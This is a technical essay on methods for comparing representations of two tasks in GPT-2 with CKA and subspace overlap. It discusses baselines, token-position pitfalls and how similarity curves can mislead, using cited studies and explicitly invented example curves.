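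A common variant keeps only the top $k$ principal components of each task. Neuroscientists use it because they can record the same neurons while an animal does different things. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* uses the alignment index

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(U_B^\top \Sigma_A U_B)}{\mathrm{tr}(U_A^\top \Sigma_A U_A)},$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance matrix for task A, and the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the top $k$ components for each task. It is the variance of task A that task B's components capture, as a share of the most that any $k$ directions could capture. The choice of $k$ matters at the extremes. If $k$ is the total number of dimensions, the index is always 1. If $k = 1$, it can be low only because the tasks have different leading components. The motor cortex study used 15.

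The alternative is to compute the principal angles between the two subspaces. The angles are all zero if the subspaces are identical and all 90 degrees if they are orthogonal. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* does this for 12-dimensional subspaces, with artificial data as a baseline. Work on language models has adopted the method. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) averages the squared cosines of the angles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) compares the subspaces that a Llama model uses for the same kind of variable in different tasks, and finds that overlap for the output variable rises around layers 16 to 20, far above the overlap of 1,000 random pairs.

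Random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat in GPT-2. Two random 15-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of only about 0.02, but activations on almost any two sets of English sentences probably vary along some of the same directions. Mechanistic Validity's *Cross-Task Overlap*, a web guide to comparing tasks such as IOI and greater-than, warns that an overlap could be residual-stream "background". A more informative baseline would be each task's overlap with ordinary text. Even if the two tasks overlap more than that, they can use the same directions for different information.

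### Which token, and which part of the layer

GPT-2 has a separate residual stream at every token, so a researcher has to choose which token supplies the row. The usual choice is the final token, because the model predicts the answer there. In IOI, however, the model does much of the computation at other tokens. According to *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), information about the position of the first "John" is complete at the second "John" after layer 6, but the model doesn't finish moving that position and the name "John" to the final token until after layer 8. A curve from the final token therefore misses the detection of the repeated name, and its early points reflect little of the task.

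A curve computed at the second "John" would include the detection but miss the copying. For greater-than, the corresponding position might be the last two digits of the start year. That token doesn't strictly match the second "John", so it seems best to plot several positions and label each one.

Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose among them but mixes relevant tokens with irrelevant ones. It can also change the result a lot. In Zhou and colleagues' data, whole-sentence averages gave 0.70 and single words 0.36. An earlier paper by Del and Fishel, *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021), traced a contradiction in the literature partly to this choice. One group had found that a multilingual model's representations of different languages grow apart with depth, and another had found that they come together. The first group had represented each sentence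 by a special token and used a variant of CCA, while the second had averaged over tokens and used CKA. Del and Fishel found that the representations grew apart only when the special token was combined with the CCA variant.

The comparison also depends on which activations are recorded at the token. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, so early similarity can persist after the two tasks diverge. Subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it leaves only what that layer added. A single attention head's output is narrower still (64 numbers in GPT-2 small, before the head's output matrix) and is the best suited of the three to asking whether the tasks share components.

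These narrower choices have their own problems. CKA ignores scale, so a head that does almost nothing on one task still gets a score based on the tiny variation in its output. With 144 heads, the highest score is also likely to be high partly by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by also taking the maximum over the shuffled data and comparing the two maxima.

### The final-token trap

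The final token causes a more serious problem at the start of the curve. Suppose all IOI prompts have the same length and end in "to". This is easy to arrange when all the names, places and objects are single tokens, as in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, because any one template then gives prompts of the same length. Before the first attention layer, the residual stream at the final token is the embedding of "to" plus its position embedding. Both are the same for every prompt, so all rows of the activation matrix are identical. Centering makes every entry zero, so CKA is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

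Software may not report an error. A safeguard against division by zero typically makes the score 0, which looks like a complete lack of similarity at the input. Or rounding may leave the same tiny residue in every row of both matrices, and then the formula for ordinary CKA gives exactly 1.

If each task always ends in the same token, varying the prompt length makes the score defined but no more meaningful. The rows for each task then differ only in their position vectors, so CKA compares prompt lengths. The score is exactly 1 if each IOI prompt is as long as its greater-than partner. This is true even if the two tasks end in different tokens, such as "to" and "17" in the *IBCircuit* (2026) samples, because centering removes each task's constant token embedding.

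The rows differ only after the first attention layer brings in information from the other tokens, so a final-token similarity curve should start after that layer. Plotting the total variance at each layer also helps, because it shows where the score is based on almost no variation.

### A worked protocol, and what to report

*What Survives Distillation?* gives an unusually complete account of how its authors computed CKA. They ran GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on 1,000 texts of 64 to 256 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. At each layer they averaged the residual stream over all tokens except padding, and then computed debiased linear CKA in 64-bit arithmetic. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds. Because DistilGPT-2 has only 6 layers, they matched layers both by number and by relative depth, and the choice mattered. CKA for DistilGPT-2's last layer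 was 0.314 against the GPT-2 layer with the same number, and 0.790 against GPT-2's last layer. (Even here there is a small ambiguity. The formula for relative depth gives GPT-2 layers 6 and 8 where the list of pairs has 7 and 9.)

This protocol compares two models on the same stories, so the pairing is automatic. The scores describe ordinary text, not the IOI and greater-than prompts used in the study's other experiments. Someone comparing two tasks could copy most of the procedure but would have to add a pairing rule. A report of any similarity curve should state that rule, the number of prompts, the token position, the type of activation and the estimator, and should include a baseline, a ceiling and confidence intervals.

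Shuffling the rows of one task, within groups if there are any, gives the baseline. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their experiments, applying each one at every layer. If $b$ of $K$ shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, the p-value is $(1+b)/(K+1)$. For debiased CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Plato to Aristotle* that scores from unrestricted shuffles average exactly zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, whatever the data. With $n = 1{,}000$ prompts, the standard deviation is 0.0014, so even a very weak relation will be statistically significant.

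Gröger and colleagues also rescale the score so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes zero. Shi and colleagues object that for ordinary CKA this threshold rises with the effective dimension, so rescaling can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The simplest solution is to plot the debiased curve with the shuffled scores below it.

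The ceiling is the score between two sets of prompts for the same task. These sets must follow the same pairing rule as the tasks, for instance by using the same IOI names in row $i$ but different templates and objects. A random split doesn't work, for the reason given at the start of this section. If two sets of IOI prompts score only 0.6 against each other, then 0.55 between IOI and another task is close to the maximum. For fine-tuned copies, the natural ceiling is the score between two training runs on one task with different random seeds. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) includes this comparison.

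The standard bootstrap gives poor confidence intervals because it draws some prompts more than once, which inflates even debiased CKA. Leaving out one template or one group of names at a time avoids this, but the resulting intervals cover only variation among prompts like those tested. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared the same vision models on 23 image datasets and found that similarity scores changed from one dataset to another, most of all for pairs of models with moderate similarity. Rewriting the IOI templates may change a similarity curve in the same way.

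## What the three curve shapes are taken to show

Nobody appears to have published a similarity curve for two tasks in GPT-2 and interpreted it using the three readings. Researchers who use the readings are extrapolating from studies of fine-tuned copies of one model, studies of networks trained separately from scratch, and studies that use measures other than CKA. Some of these studies infer from a curve what a network shares, so they show what that inference requires and where it fails.

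### High early, low late

Take this invented curve for GPT-2 small, with debiased CKA at the output of layers 0 to 11 and prompts paired by a shared name:

0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.71, 0.58, 0.43, 0.33, 0.27, 0.24, 0.22

The usual interpretation amounts to this argument:

1. CKA between the tasks is high in the early layers and low in the late ones.
2. Where CKA is high, both tasks use the same encoded information.
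3. Where CKA is low, the model processes the tasks differently.
4. So the tasks reuse the same low-level features and then process them differently.

Early activations can be similar across two tasks even if only one task uses the information they share. Suppose an IOI prompt about Mary is paired with "Mary's voyage lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The early activations may vary with the name in the same way on both tasks simply because both texts contain it, but the greater-than task doesn't need the name. The fall in the later layers has other explanations too. CKA goes down if one task adds a lot of information of its own, even if both tasks still depend on the shared information.

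If the reading is right, changing the shared information in an early layer should change the answers on both tasks, and the late components that drive one task should not drive the other, though neither prediction follows from the curve alone.

A medical imaging study, *M2Diff* (Yar, Peiris and colleagues, 2026), contains a clear example of the reading. Its network reconstructs a standard-dose PET scan of the brain from a low-dose scan and an MRI scan, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. CKA between the two encoders was 0.62 in the shallow layers, which Yar and colleagues call high and attribute to shared low-level features. It was lower in the deeper layers, and they infer that the branches learn features specific to each type of scan.

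There is a simpler explanation for the 0.62. The network gradually removes noise from an image, and both encoders receive the same noisy image along with their own scan, so some similarity in the shallow layers is expected. The two branches also have the same goal, so this compares two kinds of input more than two tasks.

*What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (Du, He and Feng, 2026) is the closest study to a two-task test in GPT-2. It examines what several parties could usefully share when each fine-tunes the same model on private data. Du, He and Feng fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with LoRA, which freezes the model and learns a small update $\Delta$ to selected weight matrices (here, two in every attention layer). Each copy learned to classify template-generated reviews of either movies or products by either sentiment or tense. The sentiment and tense copies saw the same sentences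 with different instructions and labels. They trained eight copies for each of five random seeds.

Du and colleagues didn't use CKA. For each layer they computed

$$G = \Delta\,\Sigma^{1/2},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over the layer's inputs $h$. The leading right singular vector of $G$ is the input direction along which the update has the most effect. They then took the squared cosine between two copies' leading directions, which is 1 if the directions match and averages about 0.001 for random directions in 768 dimensions.

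Agreement between copies with different tasks still averaged about 0.65 to 0.67. Sharing a task raised agreement by 0.20 to 0.24, while sharing a type of review raised it by less than 0.05. At the final token, where the model gives its answer, directions for different tasks were closely aligned in the early layers and much less aligned in the later ones. This matches the pattern in the reading, and it was found in GPT-2.

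But the prompts nearly guarantee the early part of the pattern. They all end in "Answer:", so at the first layer the input at the final token is nearly the same vector $h$ for every prompt on both tasks. Then $\Sigma \approx hh^\top$ and $G \approx \Delta h\,h^\top/\|h\|$, whose leading right singular vector is $h/\|h\|$ for any update that affects $h$. Two copies would therefore agree almost perfectly even if they had learned nothing in common. This is the final-token trap again, but here it produces a high score instead of an undefined one. Agreement becomes informative only in later layers, as attention brings more of the sentence and the instruction into the final token's input.

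A control on another model, RoBERTa, suggests how much the inputs contribute. When Du and colleagues replaced the learned input directions with random ones but kept the input statistics, agreement between copies was 0.248, compared with 0.811 for the real updates. So the inputs alone produced far more agreement than chance, but much less than the real updates did. The study also compares what fine-tuning added to GPT-2, which may differ from how the original model handles two tasks.

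Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring use in their gradient comparison of twelve tasks. They multiply the overlap between two tasks at each component by a measure of how important the component is to both. A component that matters for only one task gets a weight near zero, however well its subspaces align. CKA curves have no such weighting, so the finding that early attention heads are broadly used supports the first reading better than any of the curves does. It doesn't show that CKA would have found the same thing.

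Even a correct inference that something diverges in the late layers says little about what. In *What Survives Distillation?*, CKA between GPT-2 and its compressed version, DistilGPT-2, falls from 0.9998 in the early layers to 0.967 in the middle and 0.790 at the end, with layers matched by relative depth. GPT-2 gets 94.8% of IOI prompts right, but DistilGPT-2 gets only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. On greater-than, accuracy only drops from 94.0% to 87.3%, and a head in layer 4 of the small model appears to have taken over from one in layer 9 of GPT-2. The same curve accompanies the loss of one ability and the survival of the other. (The curve comes from children's stories and not from the task prompts, which might have produced two different curves.)

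### The same labels for the opposite pattern

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, also use CKA to divide a network into shared and task-specific layers, but their shared layers are the ones with *lower* scores. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer language model, on more than 60 tasks at once, and a separate copy on each task. For each task, they ran the multi-task model and that task's single-task model on the same inputs and compared their activations at the last token.

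For many tasks, the multi-task model was less similar to the specialists in layers 1 to 9 than the original Llama 2 was. Zhao and colleagues call these the shared layers because they think training on many tasks pushed the model away from each specialist and toward general representations. In layers 10 to 15, the multi-task model was very similar to all the specialists, so they infer that these layers hold task-specific information. They describe layers 16 to 32 as refining that information.

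This doesn't contradict the first reading, because high similarity between a generalist and a specialist is a sign of specialization, while high similarity between two tasks is supposed to be a sign of sharing. Readers can cite the study for the general idea that early layers are shared and later ones are task-specific, but it reached this conclusion from nearly the reverse of the expected curve.

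The low scores in layers 1 to 9 may also reflect a difference in training length. The multi-task model trained for up to 100,000 steps and the specialists for at most 10,000, so it had more opportunity to move away from their common starting point. Some independent evidence supports calling the later layers task-specific. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, the tasks formed more distinct clusters in the multi-task model than in the original model from about layer 10 on.

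The study also includes a more familiar curve, in which similarity between the *original* Llama 2 and the specialists was high in the early layers and generally decreased with depth. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning on a single task changes the early layers very little, which is a claim about fine-tuning, not about shared features.

### High throughout

The second reading applies to a curve like this one (also invented):

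0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84

1. CKA between the tasks is high at every layer.
2. If the activations are similar at every stage, the same components must be doing the same job at every stage.
3. So the tasks share a mechanism.

The doubtful step is inferring from similar activations that two tasks use the same components. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different components for greater-than and for prompts like "1732 is smaller than 17", even when the year is the same. Because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, the year could account for much of the variation at every layer on both tasks. The similarity curve would then be high throughout, even though the tasks use separate circuits. No one seems to have computed the curve for this pair, which would make a good test case.

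Mechanistic Validity's *E10 — Cross-Task Overlap* makes a similar inference for subspaces found by intervention. It states that a shared subspace "implies a shared computational primitive", but adds that such a result can't distinguish reuse from coincidental geometric overlap. A CKA curve involves no intervention, so it should need at least as strong a caveat.

*Explaining the Effectiveness of Multi-Task Learning for Efficient Knowledge Extraction* (2022) includes a curve of this shape. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of PubMed-BERT, a language model for biomedical text, to detect different disorders in written reports of spine scans. CKA between the copies was similar at all layers, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned similar representations. That conclusion is weaker than a claim about a shared mechanism, and they also examined gradients.

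However, all the copies started as the same network, and that alone makes their activations similar. Du and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment shows how much a shared start can increase similarity, at least for weights. One of the two matrices in each LoRA update starts with random values. For copies trained on different tasks with the same kind of review, the overlap between these matrices was 0.83 when they started with the same random values and 0.04 when the values were independent.

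Common starting weights can't explain the results in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). Park trained six-layer models from scratch on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models received only an arbitrary number for each city, not its coordinates. Row $i$ of every activation matrix corresponds to the same city, so the pairing problem doesn't arise.

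Average CKA between tasks was as low as 0.48 at layer 5 for models trained on one task each, but every average was above 0.84 for models trained on two tasks each. Having a task in common made little difference. Models with no task in common averaged about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, not far below the minimum of 0.89 for repeated runs on the same two tasks.

A model that computes distances and areas can use a different procedure from one that computes angles and compass directions, but both need the location of each city. Park found that simple linear functions of the activations could recover these coordinates. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the models share information, but not that they use it in the same way.

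Similarity did partly predict transfer between tasks. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks, taught it 100 invented cities using one task at a time, and tested whether it could handle the new cities on the other tasks. Transfer between two tasks correlated with the CKA between the models trained on each task alone. Park describes the relationship as correlational and the prediction as partial.

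Under the second reading, the heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 that matter for one task should also matter for the other, in the same order and for the same reason. This is a stricter prediction than transfer. IOI and Colored Objects would be a natural pair to test, since Merullo and colleagues found that about 78% of the attention heads in their GPT-2 medium circuits are common to both tasks. If the similarity curve for this pair were low, the reading would fail in the other direction, because the tasks would share most of the attention heads in their circuits despite the low similarity.

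### Low throughout

0.12, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.11, 0.10, 0.08, 0.09, 0.08

From an invented curve like this, the third reading concludes that the tasks run on separate circuits. The argument is:

1. CKA between the tasks is low at every layer.
2. If the tasks had a component in common, CKA would be high at some layer.
3. So the components that drive one task don't drive the other.

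This conclusion depends on CKA detecting any shared component, which it can fail to do in at least three ways. First, the component's output may be a small part of the total variation. Suppose the model encodes the same yes-or-no fact identically in both tasks and its answers depend entirely on that fact, but the fact accounts for only 5% of the variance in each task. If the rest of the variance is unrelated and spread evenly over 50 directions, CKA is only about 0.12, no higher than in the early part of the invented curve.

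The way the rows are paired may also hide the relation. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with small four-layer models trained to compute properties of permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$. One property is the number of descents, places where a number is followed by a smaller one. Another is the number of recoils, which is the number of descents in the inverse permutation, so the two tasks apply the same computation to different inputs.

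When both models received the same 4,096 permutations, average CKA at the final layer was 0.1375 for eight pairs of related properties and 0.0903 for the other 112 pairs. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$), but someone who saw only the 0.1375 would probably have called it low. Meng and colleagues then gave the second model inputs transformed to match the mathematical relation between the properties, such as the inverse permutation for recoils. CKA rose for all eight related pairs and was also higher than with the wrong transformation, so at least part of the dissimilarity came from how the inputs were paired.

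Finally, a low curve may mean that the model can't do one of the tasks. One of Park's seven tasks was to decide whether two line segments cross. Models trained on that task alone never learned it, and their CKA with models trained on other tasks was near zero. They had no working circuit for crossing, so the low CKA doesn't show that crossing uses a separate one. GPT-2 small does poorly on many tasks, so it makes sense to check accuracy before interpreting a low curve.

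Conversely, models can be moderately similar without any of them having solved the task. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) compared two-layer Transformers with two older types of network on five artificial tasks, and found moderate CKA even when all the models performed near chance. Poor performance therefore doesn't reliably produce a low score.

If this reading is right, ablating one task's circuit should leave the other task intact. The permutation experiment suggests an easier preliminary check, which is to compute the score under every sensible pairing of rows. If the score between IOI and another task stays low whether the rows are matched by the first name, the repeated name or the correct answer, the result is at least not due to one choice of pairing. Still, Del and Fishel's translations show that CKA can be near zero even when the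 pairing is right.

### Curves that fit none of the readings

CKA can also rise with depth, as it did from layer 3 to layers 4 to 6 in Park's single-task models. Park reports only layers 3 to 6, so the start of the curve is unknown. A plausible reason for the rise is that the city numbers are arbitrary, so each model has to compute where a city is before its activations can resemble those of a model trained on another task. If so, the shared feature appears in the later layers, whereas the first reading assumes that shared features are low-level and come first.

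Something similar could happen in GPT-2 whenever the model has to combine information from several tokens. In IOI, the embeddings don't encode that "John" occurs twice. A second task that also depended on repeated names might become more similar to IOI only after the early heads had detected the repetition.

A curve can also dip in the middle and recover:

0.90, 0.88, 0.83, 0.72, 0.55, 0.41, 0.34, 0.38, 0.52, 0.69, 0.81, 0.86 (invented)

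When similarity falls with depth and then rises, the tasks may begin with the same features, go through separate circuits and then share a mechanism again, but the rise can also come from how the network is designed and trained. In the PET/MRI network, similarity fell with depth in the encoders and then rose in the decoders to 0.99 at the last layer. Yar and colleagues see this as convergence on shared representations for reconstructing the scan. A low final score would have been surprising, because both decoders have to produce the same image, the training objective penalizes differences between their outputs, and both receive the same mixture of features from the two encoders.

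In GPT-2, a shared answer is the equivalent of the shared image. If each IOI prompt and its partner have the same correct name, the last layers prepare to output that name on both tasks, so their activations will probably become similar whatever computation produced the name. Repeating the comparison with pairs whose two prompts have different answers would test this. If the late similarity disappears, it came from the shared answer.

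*Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports the opposite of a dip, a peak in the middle layers, in a comparison of two sizes of the Gemma 2 language model. It used SVCCA, a variant of CCA, to compare features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time. Similarity was highest in the middle layers, about 0.35 in the early layers, and 0.374 in the larger model's last layer. Even the weakest matches, at about 0.30, were stronger than chance. This single study compared two models rather than two tasks and used a different similarity score, so it doesn't show what the curve for two tasks in GPT-2 would look like. But it is evidence against assuming that language models in general have high similarity in their early layers.

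The last common shape is a single sharp drop:

0.89, 0.90, 0.88, 0.89, 0.87, 0.88, 0.86, 0.87, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30, 0.28 (invented)

A drop in similarity at layer 8 suggests that the model starts to process the two tasks differently there, so that layer is a reasonable place to start looking for the responsible heads. But a layer can also cause a drop by writing a few high-variance directions that have little to do with the answer.

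*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* reports a break of this kind for RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT. After fine-tuning, the top few layers were highly dissimilar to every layer of the original model, but they were very similar to one another when the study compared two fine-tuned models. The drop in similarity to the original doesn't mean that the two fine-tuned models differed from each other. A curve has the same limitation, because it compares each layer in one task only with the same layer in the other. Computing CKA between every layer of one task and every layer of the other would show whether similar activations reappear at a different depth.

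### Why no fixed threshold separates high from low

All three readings require a decision about which scores count as high. Published studies give no consistent answer:

| Source | What it compares | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yar and colleagues | Encoders for two types of scan | Not stated for deeper layers | 0.62 in shallow layers |
| *What Survives Distillation?* | GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 0.790 in late layers | 0.9998 in early layers |
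| Park | Models trained on different tasks | 0.48 (one task each) | Above 0.84 (two tasks each) |
| Meng and colleagues | Models trained on one property each | 0.0903 (unrelated) | 0.1375 (related) |

The score that counts as high for the PET/MRI encoders is well below the one that counts as degraded for DistilGPT-2. Scores are also inconsistent within a single study. When Meng and colleagues trained models on four properties each, average CKA between models with no related properties was 0.2935, more than twice the score for related properties in the single-property models. Nor did average CKA rise steadily with the number of related pairs. It was 0.2752 for one pair, 0.2662 for two and 0.3648 for four, and CKA rose at every step in only one of the twelve runs.

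Some guides give cutoffs anyway. Mechanistic Validity's *E04 — Centered Kernel Alignment* has a table for interpreting CKA in circuit research. In it, a CKA above 0.9 between the full model and one with components ablated means that the remaining circuit preserves nearly all of the representational structure, and a CKA below 0.5 means that the ablation destroyed a significant amount of it. These cutoffs are for comparing one model on the same prompts before and after an intervention, where a perfect score is possible. The table has no entry for comparing two tasks, and there is no reason to expect the cutoffs to carry over.

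However, the score depends not only on the relation between the tasks but also on the number of prompts, the effective dimension, the token position and the pairing rule, several of which can change from one layer to the next. With the 4,096 permutations and 256 dimensions in Meng and colleagues' experiment, ordinary CKA between completely unrelated activations could have been as high as 0.06. That would be a large part of the 0.0903 for unrelated properties, although the true contribution was probably smaller. Tang and colleagues found an average score of 0.69 between unrelated language models that processed the same text, even after debiasing.

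Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem with their gradient subspaces, which vary in dimension across components and tasks. They compared each overlap with those between random subspaces of the same sizes and flagged it only if it exceeded 95% of them. For a CKA curve, shuffling the rows gives a similar chance baseline, and comparing two differently worded sets of prompts for the same task gives the ceiling.

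Both references are needed at every layer because the ceiling can change with depth. Suppose two sets of IOI prompts score 0.95 against each other in an early layer but 0.33 in a late one. If the similarity between IOI and another task falls from 0.60 to 0.30 over the same layers, the two tasks become more alike relative to the ceiling.

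## How a similarity curve can move without a change in mechanism

Even with a baseline and a ceiling at every layer, a similarity curve can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to which components GPT-2 uses. The residual stream carries content forward from earlier layers, a few prompts or dimensions can have very large activations, and the two tasks can have similar prompts or answers. Any of these can produce a curve shaped like one in the three readings, but a researcher can check for all of them.

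### Old content in the residual stream

Suppose each pair of prompts shares a name, which the residual stream encodes identically for both tasks, and the rest of the stream is unrelated between them. Let the shared content have variance $s^2$ along each of $D$ directions, and the task-specific content variance $t^2$ along each of $D$ other directions. With many prompts:

- Only the shared content correlates across the tasks. Leaving out a factor of $n^2$, it contributes $Ds^4$ to the numerator of CKA.
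- Within each task both kinds of content count, so each norm in the denominator is $\sqrt{Ds^4 + Dt^4}$.

Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s^4}{s^4+t^4}.$$

Because the formula squares the variances, the larger part affects CKA by more than its share of the variance. If a fifth of the variance is task-specific, then $s^2 = 4t^2$ and CKA is 16/17, or 0.94. CKA is 0.80 if the task-specific share is a third, 0.50 if it is half, and 0.20 if it is two thirds.

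Now suppose that GPT-2's layers do nothing in common for the two tasks. The shared name comes from the embeddings, and every layer adds only task-specific content, whose share of the variance grows steadily from 5% after the first layer to 60% after the last. The similarity curve is then

1.00, 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.69, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.31

The tasks diverged at the first layer here, but a reader would usually take the curve to mean that they share their early processing and diverge later. If the task-specific share never rose above a fifth, the curve would stay at 0.94 or higher, and the tasks would appear to share a mechanism.

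These numbers depend on which directions the layers write to. If the task-specific content lies in the same $D$ directions as the shared content, it lowers CKA to 0.64 when it makes up only a fifth of the variance. Shared content affects the score even more when it is concentrated in fewer directions than the rest. That is why matched groups of prompts could give 0.76 in the earlier pairing example with only a fifth of the variance in common.

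Early content survives into later layers of GPT-2. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), linear classifiers recovered a word's inflection (whether a noun is plural, for example) from GPT-2 small's activations with 94% accuracy at the start of the network and 91% at the end. Accuracy for the word's dictionary form fell further, from 84% to 53%. There is also evidence that the residual stream carries some content forward. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), massive activations (single values far larger than the rest) arose in early layers of GPT models and persisted from then on. In networks without residual connections, they still arose early but largely stopped propagating.

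The simplest control is to compute CKA on what each layer adds instead of on the running sum. In the invented example above, this would give zero at every layer. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) computes CKA separately on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, but does so to compare independently trained models. A high score for these updates is still ambiguous, since a layer that reads the stream may write something that varies with the name even if the task doesn't require it. A layer that deletes the name would also produce similar updates on both tasks.

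The alternative is to remove the shared part. If each name appears in several pairs, one can compute the name's average activation in each task and subtract it from that task's activations for the name. Any remaining similarity doesn't come from the name's average effect.

### A few prompts can determine the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far CKA can fall when some of the activations move. Take a centered activation matrix $X$, and let $S$ be a subset containing a fraction $\rho$ of its rows. Make a copy of $X$ in which every row outside $S$ moves a distance $c$ in one fixed direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between $X$ and the copy approaches

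$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the rows in $S$, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the rows, and $D$ is the effective dimension of $X$. The direction of the move doesn't matter. When $c$ is large, nearly all the variance in the copy comes from the gap between the rows that moved and the rows that didn't, so its Gram matrix records little except which group each prompt belongs to. The limit measures how well that division happens to match the layout of $X$.

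The subset can be a single prompt. (Moving all the others one way is the same as moving that prompt the other way, because centering removes the difference.) With $n = 1{,}000$ prompts, an effective dimension of 25, and an outlier whose original activation has average length, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 1\times\sqrt{25} \approx 0.005,$$

even though the other 999 activations are identical.

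The outlier has to move a long way for this to happen. If it moves in a direction along which the other prompts don't vary, CKA is still about 0.89 after a move of 10 times the typical activation's length, but falls to about 0.22 after a move of 30 times. Davari and colleagues also found that moving one image's activation, out of an image classifier's activations on 10,000 training images, could drastically lower CKA, but only if it moved relatively far.

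Moving the activations for a whole class of images had a stronger effect. Davari and colleagues moved them in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes, and CKA with the original activations quickly fell to about zero. A single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. In a test on artificial data, they drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. Both linear CKA and RBF CKA with the wider bandwidths soon dropped below 0.2, so computing the curve with both kernels isn't enough to guard against this effect. RBF CKA with $\sigma$ at 0.2 of the median distance was unaffected, but Davari and colleagues warn that it may capture only trivial local relationships at this setting.

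Davari and colleagues used ordinary CKA for these tests. Debiased CKA, by contrast, stays at 1 when a single outlier moves in a direction along which no other prompt varies. Only the outlier's inner product with itself changes appreciably, and the debiased estimator omits that diagonal entry. But if two of the 1,000 prompts move 30 times the typical length in the same direction, the debiased score falls to about 0.16, because their inner product with each other is off the diagonal and is therefore counted.

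Outliers can also raise the score if they occur in the same rows of both matrices. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs contain an unusual name that shifts the activations of both prompts by 10 times the typical length, and in each of the other 990 pairs the two prompts' activations are unrelated. CKA is then about 0.96, with or without debiasing. If the shift persists in the residual stream, the curve is high throughout.

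Something similar happens in image classifiers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that in very wide or deep networks, long runs of consecutive layers have very high CKA with one another, forming a block. One principal component explains much of the variance in those layers, and removing it nearly eliminates the block. The layers still transform their input, although the high CKA might suggest that they do almost nothing.

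Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that component to a small number of images. In one trained network these all had blue backgrounds. In another, which differed only in its random starting point, they had white ones. Removing the 10% of images with the largest values on the component eliminated the block in all three training runs, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The reason is visible if one writes CKA in terms of principal components:

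$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances along the components of the two matrices, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the prompts' positions along those components, scaled to unit length. If each matrix has nearly all its variance along its first component, CKA is the squared correlation between the prompts' positions on those two components.

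Brown and colleagues found a similar block pattern in a language model, Pythia-6.9B, with high CKA within the first three layers and within the intermediate layers but low CKA between these groups and the final layer. They didn't trace it to particular inputs, so the cause could be different. The check for a comparison of two tasks is the one Nguyen and colleagues used, which is to find the prompts with the largest values on the first principal component of either task, remove 1% and then 10% of the pairs, and recompute the curve.

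### High-variance dimensions in GPT-2

A few dimensions can dominate the score even if no prompt is unusual. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, ran GPT-2 and three other models on Wikipedia text and compared random pairs of tokens by the cosine of the angle between their activations. They removed the dimensions that contributed most to this score and measured how much of the original variation in similarity the rest could explain:

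| GPT-2 layer | One dimension removed | Three dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 11 | 96.7% | 35.2% |
| 12 (last) | 81.9% | 23.2% |

In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions largely determine which tokens appear similar. These dimensions mostly respond to full stops or to the first position in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and found that removing the ones that dominate similarity in this layer barely changed the model's predictions.

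They didn't test CKA, but it weights directions by variance, so it should have the same problem. Centering, or subtracting the average, helped in most of the models, but not in the last layer of GPT-2, where one to three dimensions still drove the variation. If the two tasks have matching punctuation, the late layers could score high from that alone. If the punctuation differs, the score could fall in those layers even if the tasks have much in common in the remaining dimensions.

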